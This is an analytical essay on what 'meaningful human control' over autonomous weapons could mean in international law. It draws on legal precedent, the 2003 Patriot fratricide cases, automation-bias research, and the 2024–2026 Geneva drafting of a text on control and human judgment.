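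The list also treats very different systems alike. Some munitions cannot be recalled after launch, but a person launched them, so it is relatively easy to establish who is responsible. But a system that plans operations in place of staff officers may leave a long gap between the last human decision and a strike. Zamani asks whether meaningful human control would forbid such a system or only require an off switch, which the list does not specify. He adds that remote control can also fail, as it often did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria.

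He proposes instead that states exercise control mainly before fighting begins. They would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, review the others strictly and regularly, and build in safeguards suited to where each will operate. He compares applying the phrase on the battlefield to deciding whether one person aided a crime by using a test of state responsibility, which may be sound but is meant for a different question.

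The two uses are hard to separate this cleanly. A lawyer who reviews the Harpy NG must decide whether its users will have enough control over it, which requires some view of how much control they need in the field. The review therefore depends on the battlefield standard that Zamani wants to avoid. But he is right that an operator under attack should not have to work out what "meaningful" means. Engineers and lawyers can do that beforehand and give her a maximum flight time, a permitted area and a list of targets.

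### Open terms that the law already applies

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance what is forbidden. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves part of the decision to the driver and perhaps later to a judge. In 1992 the American scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form, and standards suit those that vary.

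Because attacks in war vary a great deal, much of humanitarian law consists of standards rather than rules. The vagueness argument's first premise is too strong if it means that a law must always provide a rule. Space law has also relied for decades on the open term "peaceful purposes".

The duty of proportionality depends on the word "excessive", but no treaty states how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military advantage, and a human rights lawyer and an artillery officer may well disagree. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal set out a test in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo. Judges were to ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. People can still disagree about the answer, but a commander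 can learn from the test whose judgement counts and which facts matter.

States have explained what "feasible" means in the duty to take precautions. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain adopted almost the same words when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998. The definition is still very open, but it was enough for the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission to find a breach in 2004. The Commission held Eritrea liable for cluster bombs its aircraft dropped near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998, because those responsible had not taken all feasible precautions.

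The existing legal test closest in wording to "meaningful human control" is "effective control". In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for crimes by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court held that even this degree of support was not enough to attribute the rebels' acts to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place.

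International judges disputed for years whether that phrase meant control of particular operations or of an armed group as a whole, but the courts still decided cases. In 1999 the Yugoslav tribunal held that "overall control" was enough where a state backed an organised armed group, even if the state had not directed each operation. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 2007 and confirmed that a state must have effective control over each operation in question. Governments have a similar dispute about autonomous weapons, where control may concern each strike or the whole mission.

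The parallel has limits. Judges apply the effective control test years after the events, with evidence, to decide which state is responsible for an act. The test does not guide an officer's next decision, and it concerns control over people, who can understand or disobey an order. It shows that courts can apply an undefined standard of control, but not that such a standard would guide a commander.

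### Whether autonomous weapons have anything similar

These open terms became workable because courts applied them to facts, armed forces turned them into procedures, and practice accumulated around ordinary cases. American forces, for example, estimate the likely civilian harm before a planned strike and refer the more dangerous cases to senior officers. The staff know what to calculate and whom to ask, even if lawyers still argue about what "excessive" means.

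No international court is known to have decided what human control over an autonomous weapon requires. Armies do have procedures, such as those in the American directive, but Zamani observes that "meaningful human control" is not a recognised military term.

Most of the clear examples from practice show what is allowed. The United States points to air defences such as Aegis and Patriot, and according to the Secretary-General's report, several states would exclude certain defensive systems from the definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An operator who approves strikes by reflex is at the other extreme. Practice is much less settled for munitions that search for targets over land for hours.

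Crootof expects that if states included meaningful human control in their legal reviews of weapons, their decisions would gradually make its meaning more concrete. But states need not publish those reviews, so one army may never learn what another concluded. The process would work much better if governments released at least a summary of how much control they required for each type of weapon.

Lawyers who dispute whether an attack was excessive agree on what to compare, which is the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. States X, Y and Z have not agreed on what to assess. Practice can refine a standard once people agree on what it measures, but State Z would learn nothing about the quality of human vetoes from a hundred flights on which nobody had a veto. The comparison with existing law therefore answers the complaint that the phrase is vague, but negotiators still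 have to resolve the ambiguity about what it measures.

### Crootof's interpretive floor

Crootof sees advantages in the phrase's imprecision. States often find it easier to accept a broad principle and work out its content later. They could agree that everyone has a right to life, for example, while differing over abortion and the death penalty. An open phrase also lets engineers, philosophers and campaigners join diplomats in the discussion. She thinks the best terms for new technology forbid the extreme cases now and let the interpretation of the rest adapt.

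She compares the phrase with two existing limits on new weapons. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature, and it must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both limits are clear at the extremes and leave room for honest disagreement in between. For example, when campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. She thinks a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control could be a useful addition to these two limits.

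Crootof's condition is an "interpretive floor". Every attack must still satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions, and nobody may interpret meaningful human control in a way that conflicts with these duties or weakens them. Usually there is no conflict, since an operator with more control is more likely to be able to take precautions. But suppose a commander can attack a depot with either a precision-guided missile or a crewed bomber. A very strict idea of control might favour the bomber, because its crew can see the target and turn back, even though the missile may be more accurate, need less explosive force and expose fewer people to danger. Crootof would reject a definition that pushed the commander towards the bomber.

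She has the same objection to ICRAC's definition, since a ship's crew could die while someone deliberates about an incoming missile. The problem is worse in cyber defence, where a person who had to approve every action would be far too slow. She leaves open whether cyberspace needs a different standard.

The floor is a sensible safeguard. It rules out readings that do harm by demanding too much control, but it does not set a minimum amount of control, although its name may suggest that it does. A treaty would need such a minimum to exclude State Z's reading, under which programming is enough, because State Z can respect all three duties and still give the phrase no further content.

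Crootof also goes beyond the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those duties protect mainly civilians, not the attacker's own troops, but she would reject any definition that puts human control first at the cost of greater risk to "soldiers and civilians". If autonomous weapons became clearly safer than the alternatives, her principle would count against human control whenever control and safety conflicted. Someone who wants a human decision for moral reasons, and would tolerate some extra risk to keep it, has no reason to accept that principle. Her floor therefore favours one side in the dispute over whether control has any value beyond legal compliance.

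The Geneva talks support her view that open wording helps states agree, although the states have postponed the argument about what that wording requires. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An automatic United Nations transcript shows that, on the same day, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that they do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Other states that joined the consensus want a treaty because they think existing law is not enough.

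### Crimes and the duties of states

Vagueness is more serious when a court may send someone to prison. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires judges to construe crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A commander should not go to prison because a judge interprets "meaningful" in a way she could not have foreseen.

The law already deals with vagueness in the rule of proportionality. An attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm is excessive, but under the Rome Statute it is a crime only if the harm would be *clearly* excessive and the attacker knew it. States could likewise accept a broad duty to keep meaningful control over their weapons, but make it a crime only to launch a weapon knowing that nobody could limit what it would strike.

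A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. In the Mekele case, the commission held Eritrea liable without finding that it had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. Making a state pay compensation for breaching an uncertain standard is also easier to justify than imprisoning a person for it, because a government has legal advisers and took part in writing the treaty. But commanders still need guidance under a broad duty on states. Each army has to translate the duty into orders, and if States X and Z translate it differently, their soldiers will follow incompatible rules.

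Even a precise requirement might not make convictions possible. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in 2016 that an obligation to keep meaningful human control would close the "accountability gap", in which a machine does something terrible and no one is criminally liable. Crootof replies that the problem of intent would remain, because if a well-tested weapon did something unforeseen, it would be clear who had been in control, but nobody would have acted wilfully. She proposes instead to create "war torts", which would make states liable for such harm and require them to compensate the victims.

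*What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a post for the European Society of International Law, takes the opposite approach. It bases the required level of control on what a court needs to establish the operator's intention, and concludes that the machine must depend on human input in real time. Programmers and manufacturers would have separate duties that follow from the operator's. If she must make every targeting decision, they must not build a weapon that can make those decisions for her.

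The two positions assume different amounts of control. Crootof's gap exists if the weapon is allowed to choose its own target after a careful launch. Requiring a person to choose each target would largely close the gap, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous in the relevant sense. A more precise rule helps a prosecutor only if it also requires the operator to know what she is attacking.

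### Whether a precise rule would last

The United States argues that technical standards for human–machine interaction could become obsolete soon after states adopt them. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might spare more civilians than the alternatives if built with later technology. In its 2024 submission, the United States draws a comparison with rocket engines, saying that the law regulates how people use a rocket, not whether it burns solid or liquid fuel.

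This argument has some historical support. In 1868 a group of states agreed at St Petersburg to ban explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a rule with an exact limit. By the First World War, airmen were firing small explosive rounds at aircraft and balloons, and states came to treat the ban as mainly protecting people from exploding bullets. The broader principle against unnecessary suffering is still in force.

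A numerical limit can also fail because nobody can justify the number. When judges at the Yugoslav tribunal tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina for the shelling of Knin, they treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the figure because nothing in the evidence supported it, and a majority acquitted him. A treaty that limited every loitering munition to 30 minutes would raise the same problem, since half an hour may be far too long over a town and needlessly short over the open sea.

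Rules about the human's role should stay useful longer than rules about the technology. A requirement that only a person may change the mission applies equally whether the software uses a neural network or something not yet invented. The five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Noel Sharkey should also last, because they describe what the person does. Negotiators could combine such rules with a general standard for situations they did not foresee.

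Rules of this kind are still open to evasion. In its 2024 submission, Palestine examined the words "without human intervention" in the common definition of an autonomous weapon. A manufacturer could escape the definition by adding one button that someone must press before the weapon fires. Palestine reported that some companies take pride in needing only minimal human input. It asked states to disregard "nominal human input", meaning an action that brings no wider information to the decision and does not change the outcome.

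That test is less precise than counting button presses, because someone must decide whether the input made a real difference. It is also much harder to evade, because a manufacturer can easily add a button but would still have to show that the person who pressed it knew something about the target and could have refused.

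## Evidence on how human operators actually control automated weapons

Palestine's proposal to disregard "nominal human input" would require someone to judge whether a person's part in an attack made any real difference. Investigators have faced much the same question when crews of automated air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, which destroyed two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, and was operated by trained soldiers in both cases.

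*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is far more likely to misidentify a target.

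### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They fired, and their missile killed both men on board the Tornado.

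The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The American investigation found no negligence, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British inquiry identified several reasons why they had so little chance of discovering the mistake:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.
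- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft also used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
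- Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* says the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the classification. This need not contradict the inquiry's shorter figure, since the three minutes run until impact. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

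This crew made a conscious decision to fire, so they meet the requirement for positive human action in Article 36's 2013 paper, but not its requirement for adequate information. They also fall short of Horowitz and Scharre's definition, which is much more favourable to existing weapons but still requires proper design and training as well as an informed decision. The definitions can therefore exclude a competent crew who believe, on the evidence in front of them, that they are about to die, as well as the button-pusher in a closed room.

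### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. All of these reports were wrong, but each seemed to confirm the others. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that they made everyone "increasingly confident".

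The officer in charge at the command centre then told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. The first available launcher fired at once, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

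The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes more of the summary, which says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were then launched, and soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining that status. The fuller quotation is compatible with Hawley's version but does not prove it. The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. According to the summary, the staff mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley thinks electromagnetic interference created a false track, and an interceptor fired at this non-existent missile found the F/A-18 instead.

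If Hawley is right, the human step that the Army had added to make sure somebody decided on each launch caused an operator to start an attack without intending to. That launch would still satisfy a treaty that required only a "positive action", because a person's action started it.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

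### Why a reliable system produced false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on military technology, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the same period. The operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch.

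Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the system was 99.99% accurate would trust each warning far too much. She would also need to know how many friendly aircraft were in the area, and the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that kind of information.

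The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews trusted the machine too much but doubts that people can supervise it reliably. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who mainly watch lose their feel for the system, notice trouble late and take longer to intervene. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and in his experience it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

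The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks to the chain of command. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Stricter human authorisation also made it harder to intercept missiles in time. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the units would have needed to intercept.

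### Whether practice has lowered the accepted standard

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that the Patriot's problems are typical of air defence. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems from around the world, and examined human–machine interaction in four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with a small but impossibly complex role.

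Their more ambitious claim is that decades of using such systems have created an unspoken norm among armed forces, a shared idea that a brief and poorly informed human check is enough. Diplomats in Geneva may therefore agree on a demanding phrase that military practice has already given a weak meaning.

One of their cases is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked bases housing American troops and expected retaliation, and its commanders had warned air defence units of incoming cruise missiles. The operator tried but failed to reach his superiors for authorisation, and had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw on a short-range radar.

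Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Tor-M1 was in automatic mode. They think manual mode is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have classified it as one. If it was in manual mode, the case is more about haste and isolation than about handing decisions to a machine. Bode and Watts would answer that such snap decisions are a normal part of operating these systems, and that blaming the operator hides how the technology shapes his choices.

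The evidence that control has declined in particular engagements is fairly strong, but the evidence for a new norm is weaker. A catalogue shows what machines can do, but governments may use a system without believing that its crew has enough control. The four detailed cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often crews supervise these systems well. The American reaction to the Patriot accidents is mixed evidence, because the Air Force imposed much stricter approval while the Army left much of its training and staffing unchanged.

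### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents have many causes, so it is hard to know how much the operators' trust in the machine contributed, but experiments can isolate its effect. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

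The experiment found that people overlook what the machine does not report and act on its wrong recommendations. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado made the second kind of mistake, though under harder conditions, because they had no accurate instrument with which to check the symbol on the screen.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote one of the definitions of meaningful human control, and Lauren Kahn tested people on a task closer to air defence. Their survey experiment, published in 2024, involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

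If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course may not solve the problem, because a brief introduction to a system could make them trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public who had no lives at stake and had not spent months practicing with one machine. The study is therefore better evidence that knowledge affects trust than of how often a military operator would make a fatal mistake.

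### Software that recommends targets

The same bias could affect people who use software to choose targets for ordinary weapons. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each attack. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that discussion of military AI at first focused on autonomous weapons, but that AI's use in targeting decisions seems to be growing.

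The most detailed allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They alleged that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

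The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot easily test either account without the army's records of who checked what.

If the officers are right, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is male would reveal that the system had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. A reviewer with a well-presented file might spot an obvious error in twenty seconds, but even an hour would not help one who saw only the machine's conclusion.

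### Lethal errors without automation

People also make fatal mistakes when they identify targets themselves. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that on 25 March 2003, three days after the Tornado accident, a British tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. On 23 March, an American A-10 attack aircraft had fired on US Marines at An Nasiriyah. Investigators blamed poor communications and a changing battle plan, among other things, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). DVIDS's *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* describes a Navy pilot who mistook an observation post for his practice target and killed six people.

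Some people conclude from such cases that human control is the wrong goal. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that adding a human sometimes makes a system perform worse, particularly when a ship must defend itself faster than a human can react, and that an illusion of control can distract from better safeguards. Hawley, who criticizes the Patriot, also thinks that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation. Crews who trusted the machine too little could be overwhelmed.

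These cases do not show which arrangement kills fewer people by mistake, because a comparison would need counts of both correct and mistaken decisions in similar conditions. The A-10 pilots, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, acted reasonably on bad information, so better information might have prevented either accident, whatever the weapon. Whether machines may eventually make fewer errors is a separate question, which bears on the moral case for a human decision.

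Automation adds the danger that many units may share the same fault. Two tank crews who misread a silhouette may do so for different reasons, but two batteries with the same software and the same broad criteria can make the same mistake at the same time. Their crews can then take the agreement between the two systems as proof that both are right.

### Which conditions of control can be measured

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. They should also be able to abort an attack. An army can measure much of this.

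Time is the easiest to measure. Engineers can record how long an operator has between the system's warning and the last moment she can stop the attack. They can also list the information on her screen and note which of it comes from sources other than the system's own classification. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggests similar questions for weapons reviews, such as which objects other than the intended targets fit a target profile, what information the weapon sends back after activation, and whether a commander can then change its instructions or switch it off.

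Hours of training are also easy to count, but they are a poor measure of skill. A better test would be to put false tracks into a realistic exercise and count how many the crew reject, and how many real missiles they also reject. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) uses a similar test of knowledge, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which someone who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado would fail this test, since they believed they were tracking a missile when there was none.

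Authority to refuse an attack can be partly measured. Written orders show who may stop an attack, but not whether that person will do so in time. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American jets in December 2024, the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Exercises could measure such delays, although people may hesitate less when no lives or careers are at risk.

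Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure the human contribution itself. They use entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. In its simplest form, the operator's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the machine did, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

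share = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

Suppose a system recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the operator never strikes without a recommendation. If she approves every recommendation, the machine's output predicts the outcome perfectly, so her share in determining the outcome is zero. If she rejects one in ten, her share is about 24%. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions in the system, and conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading.

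The measure could help detect operators who approve recommendations without reviewing them, but it does not assess the quality of a decision. The operator's share is 24% whether she rejects the mistaken recommendations or rejects one in ten at random. An attentive operator who approves everything because every recommendation is sound scores zero, the same as one who never looks. The model also leaves out timing, so it would not capture the time pressure on the Patriot crews.

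Many of these conditions depend on design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that they are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case supports this only in part. A crew in the field could not rewrite the classification criteria, but the missing codes and communications equipment were deployment failures, which certification before the contract would not have revealed.

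Measurements cannot determine how much time or information is enough. Article 36 accepts that its review questions do not mark a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. Even if an army established that a crew has 60 seconds, sees two independent sources and rejects nine out of ten false tracks, governments could still disagree about whether to let that crew fire.

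## The requirement as states have drafted it

An army can measure how much time and information an operator has, but someone must decide how much is enough. To address this, governments in Geneva have drafted a general sentence about human control and a list of measures to support it. They changed the wording repeatedly between 2019 and 4 September 2026, when the expert group adopted its final report. The chair's drafts avoided the phrase "meaningful human control".

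### From "interaction" to "control and human judgment"

The group's first agreed text was a short list of guiding principles. *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), records that the parties agreed on ten principles in 2018, added one in 2019 and endorsed all eleven that November. The added principle called for "human-machine interaction" that would ensure lawful use, and let its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. Another principle mentioned a responsible chain of human command and control, but that describes how an army is organised and does not specify how much influence anyone has over a particular strike.

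In 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented. The July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as another name for meaningful human control. That version also defined a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation, which would have closed the loophole that concerned Palestine. Article 36 welcomed the "nominal human input" wording, but the definition in the December 2025 draft no longer included it.

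By November 2024 the draft referred to "control" instead of "involvement", and Article 36 (2025) considered the draft's link between human control and legal compliance central to the text. For a while during 2025 the wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's questions to delegates that year suggest why this was easier to accept than "meaningful". He asked whether the new term acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control is needed and when. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere. With "context-appropriate", a supporter of that minimum could still argue that no context justifies less, while a government that relies on careful planning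 could argue that many contexts require no control after launch.

In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain, as Article 36 notes in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

The text of the final agreement was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it on 5 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The December 2025 draft, comments on the July 2026 draft report and automatic United Nations transcripts still show much of what the group agreed.

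"Context-appropriate" was almost certainly dropped from the agreed text. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the morning session on 1 September, records the American delegate recalling that his government had objected to the phrase and wanted the text to explain what it meant. The chair's proposal already had a separate paragraph on the factors that affect control, and the delegate suggested wording for it that covered the operational context, human capabilities and limitations, and the weapon's characteristics. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the removal of a reference to an "appropriate level". It argued that the level of control should always be the same, namely sufficient, while the measures that achieve it may vary. After the adoption, both the chair and the United States described the agreed text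 as dealing with "control and human judgment", without the qualifier.

The chair also changed the order of the words, putting "control" first because some delegations found it ambiguous to place "human" directly before it. Human Rights Watch had wanted to remove the same ambiguity in the opposite way, by attaching "human" to both nouns. The United States welcomed the change, saying that the group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated measures of control for decades. Israel feared that the old order suggested continuous human control while a weapon operates, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

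To balance the change, the chair proposed a second sentence and presented the two as a package. Under it, human beings would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the attack would comply with humanitarian law. Greece accepted the new order because this sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. The United States objected to the condition because it did not think the law requires a specific determination of legality or that making one is always practicable.

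Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which is impossible when an air defence system has seconds to react. Italy later described the adopted text as recognising judgement and control "exercised directly or indirectly", so part of the chair's second sentence was probably kept, though it is less clear whether his condition was.

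### What the measures would require

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 lists measures through which states "should ensure" judgement and control. A commander might, for example, want to launch the Harpy NG, a radar-seeking munition that can search an area for up to nine hours.

The draft would place every autonomous weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human would have to assess the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Before the launch, the commander would therefore need to know who is in charge of the munition during its flight and who has assessed whether its possible strikes are lawful. Neither the manufacturer's assurance nor a confidence score from the software would be enough.

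The draft does not specify who must make this assessment or how often. A legal adviser might approve a type of mission in January, and units might still rely on that approval in June, after refugees had moved into the area. A chain of command also guarantees little by itself, since the officer whose order preceded the destruction of an American F/A-18 in 2003 was part of one.

**Effects that people can anticipate and limit.** The people responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately". The draft links this to a prohibition on using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Our commander would have to consider what the munition might hit, what damage its warhead would do, and who might be nearby. She would not have to predict all this perfectly, because the law judges a commander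 by what she could expect beforehand. Singapore insisted on the word "anticipated" for this reason, and Canada suggested adding "reasonably".

The main way to make effects predictable is to restrict the scale of the operation. The December draft mentions four kinds of limit:

- *Types of target.* The commander could restrict the munition to the signals of particular military radars. The draft does not specify how narrow a type must be. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado had a type of target too, but its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.
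- *Duration.* She could reduce the flight to the period for which her information is likely to remain accurate. That might be forty minutes if the enemy moves its radars every hour, but the draft sets no maximum.
- *Area.* She could draw the search area around known air defence sites and exclude the villages between them. An additional measure in the December draft would have limited every operation to a defined perimeter. Stop Killer Robots regretted that it had disappeared by September, together with a restriction on the kinds of military target.
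- *Number of engagements.* She could cap how many times a system may attack before a person looks at the situation again. This matters little for a munition that destroys itself in its only attack, but a great deal for a launcher with forty missiles.

On 1 September, the chair proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. He saw no consensus on whether the text needed this when it already mentioned the scale of the operation. Turkey supported him because a commander may be unable to set a useful number in advance when many platforms operate together. If a commander releases 200 drones that can each attack once, a limit of one engagement per drone still permits 200 attacks.

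That example also shows why others wanted to keep the limit. Stop Killer Robots doubted that a system capable of unlimited engagements could be lawful or acceptable. The ICRC, supported by Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others, asked the chair to restore the reference because it gave "scale" a concrete meaning. The chair did not mention restoring it when he went through the revised report on 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

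**No significant changes by the system itself.** Under the December draft, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. If the commander set the munition to search one valley for one type of radar, it could not extend its search to the next valley or start attacking a type of lorry because it had learned that such lorries usually accompany radars. The commander would need to know before launch which settings were locked and which the software could adjust.

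It is hard to decide which changes count as significant. A munition's small detour around a storm should be harmless, but a detour over a refugee camp might not be. In September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" to reduce the ambiguity, though people could disagree about that word just as easily.

Delegates also disagreed about timing. Turkey wanted the limit to apply only while a weapon was active in an operational context. It argued that a system must retain some autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and finish its mission when an enemy jams its communications. Its alternative was to let a human authorise the later use of a modified system instead of approving each modification beforehand. This could work for a weapon that returns to base with new settings, but the authorisation would come too late for a munition that changes its target profile in flight.

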